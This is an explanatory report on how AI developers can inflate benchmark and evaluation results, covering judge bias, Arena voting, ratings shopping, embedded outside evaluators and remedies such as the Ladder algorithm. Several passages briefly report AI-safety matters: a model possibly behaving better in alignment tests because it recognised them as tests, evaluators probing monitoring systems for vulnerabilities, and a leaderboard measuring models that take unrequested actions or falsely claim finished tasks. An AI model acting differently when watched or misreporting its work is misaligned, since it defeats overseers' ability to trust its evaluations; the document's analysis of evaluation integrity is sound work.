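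Publishing every benchmark result also guards against selective reporting, even if nobody chose the benchmarks in advance. If all 20 results are disclosed, a model that is only equal to its competitor would lead on at least 16 of them just 0.6% of the time. The developer can still put its five best results at the top of the announcement, as long as the other 15 are in an appendix.

A new system is most usefully compared with whatever the reader would otherwise use. An engineer choosing between a neural network and a numerical method needs to see the network compared with the fastest numerical method that reaches the same accuracy. A customer choosing between two models needs to see both tested at settings they could afford. McGreivy and Hakim recommend that researchers explain in every paper how they chose their baseline and why it is strong. Comparing a new model only with the developer's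 previous one can show progress, but not that the new model has caught up with a rival's.

If a developer's last release reported a benchmark and the new one doesn't, readers can check for themselves whether rivals' scores on it are near the maximum. If the scores are well below it, readers can ask the developer for the missing result or wait for someone else to run the test.

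## Choosing the evaluator

A developer that chooses the evaluator can influence a test even when someone else runs it. The evaluator may be another AI model that grades answers, a crowd of voters, or an outside organisation that inspects the system.

### AI models as judges

Reading thousands of answers takes people a long time, so many benchmarks have a language model grade them. Whoever runs the benchmark picks the judge, and judges tend to favour their own answers. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) compared three models' verdicts with human votes. GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10 percentage points higher than people did, and Claude-v1 about 25 points higher. GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. Against a model that people consider equal, biases of that size would give GPT-4 an apparent lead of 70 Elo points and Claude-v1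 one of 191. Zheng and colleagues thought their data too limited to prove self-preference, and all three models are long out of date.

A judge that prefers its own answers may be right to do so. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) separated justified preference from bias by using tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. Much of the stronger models' preference for their own answers was justified. But when their own answers were wrong, stronger models were more likely than weaker ones to prefer them. Having the judge reason at length before its verdict reduced this bias.

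A model used as a judge can also favour models related to it. In *Play Favorites* (2025), Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues compared nine judges with human experts on more than 5,000 answers. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated their own answers and those of other models from their respective companies. In *Preference Leakage* (2025), Li, Sun and colleagues trained small models on the output of different large ones, then used the large models as judges. The judges favoured the small models trained on their output. A developer who trains on a model's output and then uses that model as the judge can therefore get a higher score without having seen any of the test questions.

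If a judge adds five percentage points to a model's true win rate of 50%, the model appears 35 Elo points stronger than it is, and adding more prompts to the test does not reduce this error. A developer could also try several judges and report only the best result, in which case chance as well as bias would inflate the score.

*JuStRank* (Gera, Boni et al., 2025) measured how closely different judges reproduce a human ranking. Each of 48 judges ranked 63 AI systems by their answers to ArenaHard's 500 prompts, and the study compared the results with Arena's ranking from human votes. The best judges reached a Kendall rank correlation of about 0.83, which means they put about 8.5% of the 1,953 pairs of systems, or about 166, in the opposite order from the human ranking. Two such judges could disagree with each other on as many as 332 pairs. Systems of similar quality are the easiest to reverse,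 so the choice of judge matters most when a developer claims a narrow lead.

### Crowds of voters

Developers cannot pick the voters on Arena, but a model's score still depends on who votes and what they ask. Suppose model A beats model B in 60% of votes on coding prompts and 45% of votes on writing prompts. If a fifth of the prompts are coding and the rest are writing, A wins 48% of votes overall and scores 14 points below B. If half are coding, A wins 52.5% and scores 17 points above B. The change in prompts alone moves the gap between the models by 31 points, or about ten places near the top of Arena's leaderboard.

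Voters also respond to presentation. In *Does Style Matter?* (2024), Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, who worked on Arena, added terms for answer length and formatting to the Bradley–Terry model. Longer answers won more votes, and length had a much larger effect than headings, lists or bold type. After this correction for style, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. Correcting for style requires judgement, because some longer answers win by being more helpful.

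Developers can take advantage of this by tuning a model to the crowd's tastes, as Meta did with the experimental Llama 4 Maverick, or by quoting whichever prompt category or voting site ranks their model highest. They overclaim if they describe such a score as a measure of what people in general prefer.

### Ratings shopping

A developer can choose which outside organisation evaluates its system. Economists have studied the same situation in credit ratings, where a company that issues a bond pays an agency to rate it. Skreta and Veldkamp (2009), in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity*, modelled issuers who obtain several ratings and disclose only the most favourable. In their model, published ratings are too high on average even if every agency is honest and its own ratings are unbiased.

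Suppose an AI system deserves a score of 75, and two honest evaluators each have an even chance of giving it 70 or 80.

| First evaluator | Second evaluator | Probability | Published score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 70 | 25% | 70 |
| 70 | 80 | 25% | 80 |
| 80 | 70 | 25% | 80 |
| 80 | 80 | 25% | 80 |

Suppose two evaluators each have an independent, equal chance of scoring a model 70 or 80, and the developer publishes the higher score. The published score then averages 77.5, which is 2.5 points too high. The developer doesn't need to pay for both evaluations every time. It can stop if the first score is 80 and otherwise try the second evaluator, which gives the same published scores for an average of 1.5 evaluations. Half the time, the developer runs only one evaluation, so there is no unpublished result to discover.

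The bias grows as more evaluators compete. If each independently gives a score of 70 or 80 with equal probability, the average score is 75, but the best of two averages 77.5 and the best of three averages 78.75. The bias also grows with the evaluators' disagreement. If they gave 74 or 76 instead, the best of two would average only half a point too high. Skreta and Veldkamp concluded that issuers benefit from shopping for credit ratings when assets are complex, because honest agencies then disagree more.

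Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are "no settled methods" for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control. Two competent evaluators could therefore reach quite different conclusions about the same model, which gives developers more room to shop for a favorable evaluator than a multiple-choice test does.

A developer may also be able to find a lenient evaluator without commissioning other evaluations and hiding the results. Evaluators publish their methods and past reports, so a developer can guess which one will be lenient and approach only that one.

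### The Gujarat audit experiment

The evaluators in ratings shopping are honest, but evaluators may be dishonest if their income depends on the company they evaluate. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) tested this in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. The Indian state of Gujarat required certain industrial plants to have a private auditor measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

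The experiment ran for two years and covered 473 plants. About half kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers and the regulator made four changes:

- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, set high enough to cover the cost of taking real measurements.
- A second team returned to a random sample of the plants and repeated some of the measurements.
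- In the second year, auditors earned more if their reports were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and they reported more pollution. Plants responded to the stricter audits by reducing their actual pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction coming from the worst polluters.

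Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully under the new one. This suggests that incentives, rather than a few dishonest firms, caused the misreporting. But the researchers introduced most of the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much random assignment would achieve without central payment or repeat measurements.

### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

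AI companies choose their own evaluators, as the plants did under Gujarat's old system. OpenAI has supported outside testing of early versions of its models since GPT-4. It describes this testing as open-ended, with each team using its own methods to assess a capability. In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI went further and let evaluators work inside their companies.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and is in early discussions with other organisations, including Hugging Face. It wants evaluators to be expert and independent, so they can't hold equity in Anthropic or depend on it financially or operationally.

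*Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto what METR's six embedded staff publish. However, Anthropic may require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026).

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, named four evaluators: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Two of them have described their terms in detail, Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). The table compares their terms with those METR published in its first report from inside Anthropic.

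| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the evaluator | Anthropic | OpenAI, which also approves each staff member | OpenAI |
| Scope | Employee-like access; the first report covered how far AI speeds up Anthropic's research | Six weeks on OpenAI's own alignment tests; OpenAI decides on requests for more access | Four months on whether models subvert their developers' controls |
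| What the company may remove | Any non-public information | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Other limits on publication | No veto | No results on models used only inside OpenAI | Information from staff needs OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof |
| What the evaluator may disclose | Whether redactions occurred and affected its findings | Whether restrictions affected its conclusions, and which access requests OpenAI refused | How redactions affected its conclusions, and any refusal to confirm |

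OpenAI can also ask evaluators to delay publication. None of these terms lets a company suppress a report simply for being unfavourable. But a company could remove the evidence that makes a finding convincing, and readers would then have to trust the evaluator's conclusion.

The ban on Transluce publishing results from internal models is a larger gap. Its staff will have access to at least one such model. If they find that it deceives people, they can't tell the public. They can tell the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the complete findings.

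*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of the other two assignments. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date and will set its own priorities within the agreed access. Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

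The four evaluators are examining different questions, so OpenAI cannot collect four answers to the same question and publish only the best one. But it agreed on each evaluator's scope in advance, and anything outside all four scopes goes unexamined, so choosing the questions has much the same effect as choosing benchmarks.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September that evaluators would have "employee-like access". In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company has not approved in advance. Transluce says its own access is not comparable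 to an employee's. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

OpenAI also told NPR that there are currently no standards for embedded evaluations. But the AI Evaluator Forum has published a standard for outside evaluation more generally, AEF-1, which sets out minimum operating conditions for evaluators. Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its OpenAI pilot. That won't widen the evaluators' access, but it would let readers compare one evaluator's terms with another's.

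### What METR has published about Anthropic

METR's reports show that an evaluator chosen by the developer can publish unwelcome findings. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In another exercise, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

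METR (2026) also reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but found several of the supporting arguments weak. Its main objection was that the model may have behaved better in alignment tests because it recognised them as tests. METR published reviews of both the original report of 11 February and the revised version of 3 March, and recommended the first review. If an evaluator published only its review of the final version, readers might not learn about weaknesses that the developer had corrected after the evaluator pointed them out.

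In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks at the company, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, and held some 15 interviews.

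METR's headline figure of roughly twice the earlier rate relied on a measure Anthropic had supplied, its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Scores on that version had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Other reasonable choices of method gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The result therefore depends a good deal on which models and methods are used, even when an outsider does the analysis.

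Readers cannot check much of the reasoning. METR wrote that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, along with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. By contrast, the redactions in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, left out nothing important to its conclusions except where the report said so. Using one evaluator for all four companies also made it harder for any of them to look for a more favourable one.

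*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff to check Anthropic and is not independent of it. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre which also hosts some of those employees. Rules for financial auditors would treat living with or dating someone at the audited company as a conflict of interest. METR's critical findings are evidence that these ties have not silenced it, but they cannot show whether METR would have been harsher without the ties.

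### How much of the Gujarat design carries over to AI

Central payment is meant to stop evaluators depending on the companies they examine. METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November report, though it received free use of Anthropic's models, and Transluce is taking none from OpenAI beyond computing costs, equipment and workspace. Both evaluators still depend on the companies for permission to do their work. Gujarat's plants had to accept an audit by law, but Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes, as SE Gyges points out. OpenAI and Transluce intend to carry out a fuller assessment in early 2027 but haven't settled the details, so Transluce could lose that work if the pilot goes badly for OpenAI.

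Random assignment would be harder to copy, since few organisations have the expertise and each has to handle trade secrets safely. Security concerns justify letting a company screen evaluators and reject those who fail, but they don't justify letting it choose among those who pass.

Repeat measurements work well for capability scores, because a second team can rerun a benchmark if it has the same model version, questions and settings. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said repeatable tests and evaluators' expertise matter alongside access.

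An assessment based on redacted company data is much harder to repeat. In November 2026 a committee of the UK's House of Commons asked Anthropic for the unredacted METR report. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), refused on 4 December but accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day that commercial sensitivity might justify withholding the material from the public but not from a committee that would keep it confidential. He asked for a copy by 11 December. The committee could check METR's reasoning without helping Anthropic's competitors, if it had experts able to judge it.

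Paying evaluators for accuracy requires a correct answer to compare their reports with. In Gujarat, a second reading at the same chimney provided that answer. Rerunning a benchmark can do the same for a reported score, but there is no accepted way to measure how likely a model is to resist human control. For such questions, an evaluator could earn a bonus only for following the agreed method, which does little good if the method is poor.

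### Arena's paying customers

Arena now earns money from developers whose models it ranks. In September 2025 it launched AI Evaluations, a paid service that gives AI developers and other businesses a detailed analysis of how models perform with its users. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the service's annualized revenue had reached $100 million by June 2026, more than three times the December figure. In October, Arena raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026).

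Credit-rating agencies have the same conflict of interest, because the issuers they rate pay them. A customer that provides a tenth of Arena's revenue pays about $10 million a year. Arena's chief executive acknowledges that customers pay according to use and that the income isn't recurring, so a developer unhappy with its ranking could quickly cut its spending. Arena could please a customer without falsifying any votes, because it decides how often each model appears, which votes to filter out and when to retire a model, and many of these decisions require judgement.

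Arena argued when it announced the funding that the world needs a neutral third party to test whether AI is safe and behaves as people expect in real use, because models can now recognise fixed benchmarks as tests. Its best protection against bias is that users vote before they know which models they are judging, so a customer cannot buy their votes. Arena also has a commercial reason to be fair, since developers would have little use for its ratings if the public stopped believing them. Credit rating agencies had the same reason before the 2008 financial crisis, but they still gave top ratings to many mortgage securities that later failed.

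The paid analyses make ratings shopping easier than the public leaderboard does, because a customer could quote only the flattering parts.

Arena has since added a preliminary alignment leaderboard. It tests whether models take actions nobody asked for, misattribute statements, or falsely claim to have finished a task. IT之家 reports that several OpenAI models were near the top, with Claude Opus 5.5 sixth and Claude Fable ninth. A company's rank on such a leaderboard can affect its reputation for safety as well as its sales, so developers have more reason to care how Arena runs it.

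None of this is evidence that payment has changed a ranking. Researchers could look for an effect by measuring developers' scores, sampling rates and filtered votes before and after they became customers, then comparing the changes with those for developers who never paid. They would need to know who Arena's customers are and when each began paying.

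## Test designs that take the choice away from developers

A test organiser can prevent much of this inflation by making the choices itself, or by having developers make them before they see any results. Every such design requires money, time or secrecy, and most leave some smaller choice open.

### Server pairing on the Computer Go Server

The Computer Go Server (CGOS) rates programs that play the board game Go. Like the pairing pools on chess servers, it decides who plays whom, so programmers cannot raise a program's rating by choosing weak opponents. Programmers still supply the computer and the internet connection, as computer-go.info's *Go Servers that support Go-playing bots* explains, so they control the hardware and can disconnect when the rating is at a peak.

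Server pairing also doesn't keep ratings accurate when the pool of programs changes. In January 2021 the programmer Rémi Coulom reconnected his program Crazy Stone with the same neural network and hardware as a version from about three years earlier. He expected almost the same strength, but the old version had a rating of 4065 and the new one only 3618. The server's maintainer, Yamashita, discussed the cause with Coulom and other programmers in *CGOS source on github* (2021).

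CGOS fixes its scale by giving an old program, GNU Go, a permanent rating of 1800, according to the notes to its source code. Coulom suspected that the programs between GNU Go and the neural networks had disappeared. These programs beat GNU Go easily and lost easily to the networks, whose ratings had therefore risen far above 1800. Once the networks had to play GNU Go directly, their ratings couldn't rise as high. Yamashita pointed out that successive generations of strong programs had also played few games against each other. Treating the two versions of Crazy Stone as one program barely changed the ratings of other old programs, so Coulom advised against altering the official list.

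An organiser can reduce this drift by keeping a variety of old programs running, though this requires computers to run them on. David Wu, who develops the Go program KataGo, thought this mattered most, but he also described another problem. In some matchups, perhaps 30% of games entered the same complicated opening, where one program had a blind spot and immediately fell behind. He suggested starting games from positions in human professional games and having each pair of programs play each position twice, swapping colours.

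### All-play-all matches in Kaggle Game Arena

In an all-play-all tournament, every competitor meets every other equally often, so none gets a favourable mix of opponents. Kaggle Game Arena, a Google platform on which language models play games, started with this format. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* announced a knockout exhibition between eight models in August 2025. The ranking would instead come from more than a hundred matches between each pair of models.

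*Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version in which each pair of models played 40 games of chess, 20 with each colour. Each pair also played 20,000 hands of poker, playing every deal twice with their seats and cards swapped, which removed much of the luck. The organisers chose which models to test and used the publicly available interfaces and default settings, so developers could not refuse opponents or choose between private variants.

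The main drawback is cost, because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of models. Ten models form 45 pairs, and 39 form 741. Plomecka, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Schedule, Rank, Profile*, cut the cost by spending fewer games on pairs whose order is already clear:

1. The scheduler fits a Bradley–Terry model to the results so far in one game, such as chess.
2. For each pair, it divides the gap between the two strengths by the gap's standard error and converts the result into a confidence that the order is right.
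3. A pair keeps its full quota of games while that confidence is 95% or less. At 98% the quota falls to 78% of its original size, and at 99% to about half.
4. If later results lower the confidence, the quota rises again.

With 39 models and ten games, the scheduler used 147,015 matches instead of 384,200, which cut the cost from $3.807 million to $1.438 million. Pairs of models rated within 40 points of each other played nearly all of their allotted matches, while pairs at least 500 points apart played about 16%.

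The researchers checked the method by replaying a complete chess tournament between 18 models. The scheduler needed 1,462 of the 6,120 games and put 1.1% of pairs in a different order from the full results. Spreading the same number of games evenly misordered 2.1%. They tested this only for chess. An uneven schedule also brings back some dependence on opponents if a single strength score doesn't describe a model well.

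The organiser's choices can also affect the ranking. In the platform's first ten-game release, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had almost the same overall rating. Opus 5 beat Sol at every board game except chess, while Sol won at poker and bargaining. The organiser could therefore have put either model ahead by choosing different games.

The organiser here, Google, is itself a developer, and its Gemini 4 Carbon leads the current ranking by 63 points. There is no evidence that Google picked games to suit its model, the platform's code is public, and wins and losses are objective. Plomecka and colleagues also tried six other ways of combining the results, and at least four of the top five models stayed in the top five each time. But all six used the same ten games. An outside body could remove the remaining doubt by choosing the games.

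### Registered entries and limits on submissions

An organiser can stop best-of-N selection by asking developers to register each entry before testing, including the model version, settings and number of attempts. The organiser then publishes every registered result. This works only if developers can't run the test privately beforehand, because otherwise they could try ten variants and register only the best one.

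TREC, an annual evaluation of search systems, avoids that problem by using new queries each year and taking submissions only once. Craswell, Mitra and colleagues (2021), in *MS MARCO*, call this the gold standard for avoiding repeated use of the same test. Their own leaderboard, MS MARCO, stays open all year and has looser rules. A group may submit at most two entries a month, only one of which may be a minor variation, and every submission is public. On the document-ranking leaderboard, each entry also answers some extra queries that don't count towards its public score, which lets the organisers check for overfitting.

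By early 2021, the three most active institutions on that leaderboard had made 12, 11 and seven submissions, but the top entry came from an institution that had made only two. When the organisers repeatedly resampled the 5,793 public queries, that entry stayed first 91% of the time. On 45 extra queries, it typically ranked third or fourth, dropping to fifth or sixth when assessors labelled the answers more thoroughly. Because there were so few extra queries, these lower rankings are only weak evidence that the public score was too high.

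A limit of two entries a month still allows 24 a year, and the luckiest of 24 identical entries would score nearly two standard deviations too high. Limiting each group's entries also cannot stop the field as a whole from overfitting. Craswell and colleagues warn that groups copy whatever has scored well, and some of what they copy may work only on the test's queries.

### Five recommendations for Arena

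Singh and colleagues asked Arena to make five changes. Two would restrict best-of-N selection by publishing every private score permanently and limiting each developer to, for example, three private variants at a time. The other three would mostly restrict Arena's own choices about which pairs of models to show, which models to retire and whether to announce those retirements.

A limit of three at a time would not be enough alone, because a developer could test 27 variants in nine batches. At 1,000 votes each, the best of three identical variants scores about nine points too high, and the best of 27 scores about 22 points too high. In their fuller account of the proposal, Singh and colleagues ask for a cap on the number of variants tested for each model launch, which would stop developers from using batches to get around the limit. They want the cap to apply to the whole company, because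 outsiders can't tell which models on a company's own servers belong to the same family.

### The case against compulsory disclosure

Arena has defended its policy of publishing results only for publicly available models, and restated it in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. The policy has some value for readers, who would have little use for a leaderboard full of models they can't try.

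Arena also argued that developers can't just report their highest score, because it publishes only the score of the model they release. Willison objected that a developer can release whichever variant scored highest and quietly drop the others. The policy, if Arena enforces it, stops a developer from quoting one variant's score for another, but Willison is right that it doesn't stop best-of-N selection. According to The Decoder, Arena also argued that private testing helps developers find the variant users prefer. That justifies allowing the tests, but not hiding how many there were.

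Stronger objections are that publishing scores before a launch could tell rivals what a company is about to release, and that a poor score for an abandoned experiment could damage the company's reputation even though no customer would ever use that model. Developers might respond by leaving Arena and testing on private panels of users, and the public would learn less. Luck in those private tests would at least not affect the Arena score, which would be based on votes from a different test.

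Delaying publication would meet most of these objections. Arena could publish all the scores from a batch when the developer releases a model from it, or after six months if it releases none. The variants could stay anonymous, because readers need only their number, scores and vote counts to judge how much luck may have helped the winner.

### Matching the tested model to the released one

Arena sometimes asks for written confirmation that the tested and released models match. Game Arena doesn't need this because it tests only public versions, but it has to wait for their release.

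A developer that lets people download a model can register a fingerprint of the file before the test. A fingerprint is a short code, computed from the file's contents, that changes if anyone alters the model. Anyone who downloads the released file can compute the code again and check that it matches the registered one.

A fingerprint is little help when a model stays on the developer's servers, because outsiders can't see the file. The organiser has to test the public version again instead and compare scores. With 1,000 Arena votes for each version, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 16 points, so it would have to exceed 30 points to be unlikely to be due to luck. This check would probably have caught the Llama 4 Maverick substitution, but it would miss a small change.

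Even a fair match's result can go out of date if the developer updates the model without changing its name. Plomecka and colleagues tie each entry in their ranking to a fixed version of a model. If the harness, the software that connects the model to the game, changes, they count the model as a new entry. When they updated the harness, they had to retest eight models in 34,725 matches, nearly a quarter of all the matches in the ranking.

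### Sealed questions and limited feedback

An organiser can keep its questions secret so that developers can't train on them or use them to choose a model variant. But if the model runs on a company's own servers, the company can record the questions sent to it. The questions may therefore stay secret for only one test, after which the organiser needs new ones.

Scores can give away information even if the questions stay secret. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, showed how to exploit this on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions. Competitors there predict hidden labels, such as whether a photograph is good or bad, and see a score after each submission. An attacker can raise the score without looking at a single photograph:

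1. Submit many sets of random labels, which on average are 50% correct.
2. Keep the sets that scored at least 50%.
3. For each photograph, submit the label that most of the kept sets chose.

Each set that the attacker keeps is slightly better than chance on the scored photographs, and a majority vote combines these small advantages. With 500 random submissions and 4,000 scored labels, the final entry would get about 58% of those labels right, but still only 50% on any other photographs. Developers who keep whichever changes raise their score can cause a milder version of this without meaning to cheat.

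### The Ladder algorithm

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, limits what a competitor can learn from each submission:

1. Set a margin, such as one percentage point.
2. Score the competitor's first entry, round the score to the nearest multiple of the margin and show it.
3. Score each later entry privately.
4. If the new score beats the displayed one by more than the margin, round it and display it.
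5. Otherwise, show the old score again.

| Entry | Private score | Score needed | Score shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | None | 70% |
| 2 | 70.4% | Above 71% | 70% |
| 3 | 71.3% | Above 71% | 71% |
| 4 | 71.1% | Above 72% | 71% |
| 5 | 72.6% | Above 72% | 73% |

After entry 2, the competitor learns only that the change didn't produce a large improvement. It can't tell whether the score rose by 0.4 points or fell by 5, so it can't collect many small, lucky gains.

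On an ordinary leaderboard with n questions and k entries, the attack can produce an error proportional to √(k/n). Blum and Hardt prove that the Ladder's error is at most roughly proportional to ∛(log(k)/n). With the same questions, going from 100 entries to 10,000 multiplies the attack's error on an ordinary leaderboard by ten, but raises the Ladder's error bound by only about 26%.

A fixed margin is hard to choose in advance, so another version of the method calculates one. It compares the new entry with the previous best on each question and takes the standard deviation of the differences, s. The margin is one standard error, s/√n, where n is the number of questions. Under the random-label attack, this version's error stayed about as small as chance would produce, while scores under Kaggle's usual method became badly inflated.

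They also replayed 1,785 submissions from a Kaggle competition on photo quality. The Ladder produced almost the same ranking as Kaggle, differing in the final top ten only at sixth and eighth place. The competition had shown little overfitting, so this result suggests that the Ladder does not harm an honest contest, but it is not evidence that the Ladder would correct a distorted one.

The Ladder's main drawback is that competitors get no credit for small improvements. If two entries give different results on 50 of 500 questions, the margin needed for credit is about 1.4 points. According to Xu and colleagues, the median increase in the top score on SWE-bench Verified in 2025 was only 0.8 points.

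A competitor can also get around a separate Ladder for each team by using several accounts. Blum and Hardt suggest running a Ladder for each place on the leaderboard instead, so that a new entry has to beat the current holder of that place by the margin, no matter who submitted it. Neither version removes luck from a competitor's first score.

### Drawing evaluators by lot

The Gujarat experiment assigned auditors at random and paid them from a central fund. For AI systems, an organiser could keep a list of qualified evaluators, let developers object to any of them on security grounds, and then pick one at random. Developers would pay into a shared fund, and the evaluator would receive the same fee from it whatever the results.

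In the earlier example, honest evaluators give 70 or 80 with equal probability, and publishing the better of two scores creates a 2.5-point bias. Drawing a single evaluator at random removes that bias.

Luck still affects scores when developers can't choose their evaluators. If two equally good systems get separate evaluators, there is a 50% chance that their scores will differ by ten points. Averaging two evaluators' scores for each system cuts that chance to 12.5% but doubles the cost. Having the same evaluators test both systems is better for comparing them, provided each evaluator is equally strict with both.

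The design fails if developers control the list or the fund, or if an evaluator hopes to win other work from the company it is judging. It also fails if a developer can withdraw after seeing which evaluator it has drawn, because it could keep withdrawing until it drew a lenient one.

### Correcting the winner's score

When an organiser has already published a leaderboard, statisticians can estimate how much luck inflated the top score. Xu and colleagues do this by resampling the benchmark's tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks, the method works as follows:

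1. Make a table showing which tasks each system solved.
2. Draw 268 tasks at random, allowing repeats.
3. Rank all the systems again on this smaller set.
4. Take the winner's score on the smaller set and subtract the same system's score on all 500 tasks. The difference is the winner's excess.
5. Repeat 5,000 times and average the excess.
6. Rescale the average to the full benchmark and subtract it from the published top score.

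If N is the number of tasks and m the number in each draw, then

adjustment = √(m/N) × average excess

The rescaling is necessary because luck affects an average over 268 tasks more than an average over 500. The scaling factor is √(268/500), or about 0.73, so an average excess of about 1.2 points becomes an adjustment of 0.9.

The method works better for close contests when it draws fewer tasks than the benchmark contains. Suppose two systems are equally good but one is ahead by luck. In a draw of 500 tasks, that system's lead would carry over and it would win too often. With fewer tasks, luck varies more from draw to draw, so the original lead matters less.

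Seven of the 14 benchmarks needed an adjustment of more than one percentage point. The table gives some of the results. The leading group contains the systems that the method can't clearly separate from first place.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Published top score | Adjusted score | Systems in leading group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildBench | 988 | 79.8% | 79.7% | 2 of 63 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 79.2% | 78.3% | 13 of 173 |
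| SWE-bench Multilingual | 300 | 72.7% | 71.2% | 9 of 14 |
| Tau2 Retail | 114 | 84.2% | 82.0% | 5 of 7 |
| Tau2 Telecom | 114 | 98.3% | 98.1% | 1 of 7 |
| LiveBench instruction following | 50 | 86.8% | 82.9% | 19 of 81 |

Small benchmarks usually need larger adjustments, but the size of the adjustment also depends on how close the top scores are. The two Tau2 tests have the same number of tasks, but on Telecom one system is clearly ahead, so luck had little influence on which system came first.

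On SWE-bench Verified, the two tied leaders came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of the draws, and the third-place system came first in 26.4%. The seven record gains in 2025 that were smaller than the estimated inflation are therefore poor evidence that the new systems were better. But the estimate comes from the February 2026 leaderboard, so the inflation may have been different when each earlier record was set.

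Xu and colleagues tested the method in two ways. In the split-half check described earlier, the correction cut the average error from 2.38 points to 0.73. In simulations based on SWE-bench Verified, where they knew the true scores, it cut the winner's average excess from 1.41 points to 0.21. The typical error in a single simulated benchmark fell much less, from 1.97 points to 1.55, because the method corrects for average bias but can't be used to tell how lucky a particular winner was. The 0.9-point figure is also approximate, since other ways of resampling the tasks gave 1.12 to 1.20.

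The method cannot correct for variants that a developer never disclosed, because it can only re-rank the systems in the table. Suppose a developer tests ten variants and publishes one, which is the only system in the table. That variant would win every draw, scoring above its full-benchmark score in some draws and below it in others. Its average excess, and therefore the adjustment, would be zero, however much luck had helped it beat the other nine. Adding rival systems to the table would produce an adjustment for picking the best of the published systems, but not for the developer's earlier choice among its own variants.

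### Reading a claim

Suppose a company announces, "Heron is the world's best coding model. It leads the CodeVote leaderboard by 20 points." Heron and CodeVote are fictional. CodeVote works like Arena, and each model has 3,000 votes.

On these figures, a 20-point lead means Heron would win about 53% of votes against its rival. The lead has a standard error of about nine points, so luck alone would rarely produce it if the company had tested only one model.

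| Question | Answer that supports the claim | Answer that weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| Did users vote on the model that customers get? | Yes, through the public interface | No. The score is then almost no evidence about the product |
| Who chose the opponents? | CodeVote did | The company could refuse some. The score then describes only the opponents it accepted |
| How many variants did the company test? | One, or several with all private votes discarded | Ten identical ones, with private votes counted. About ten of the 20 points may be luck |
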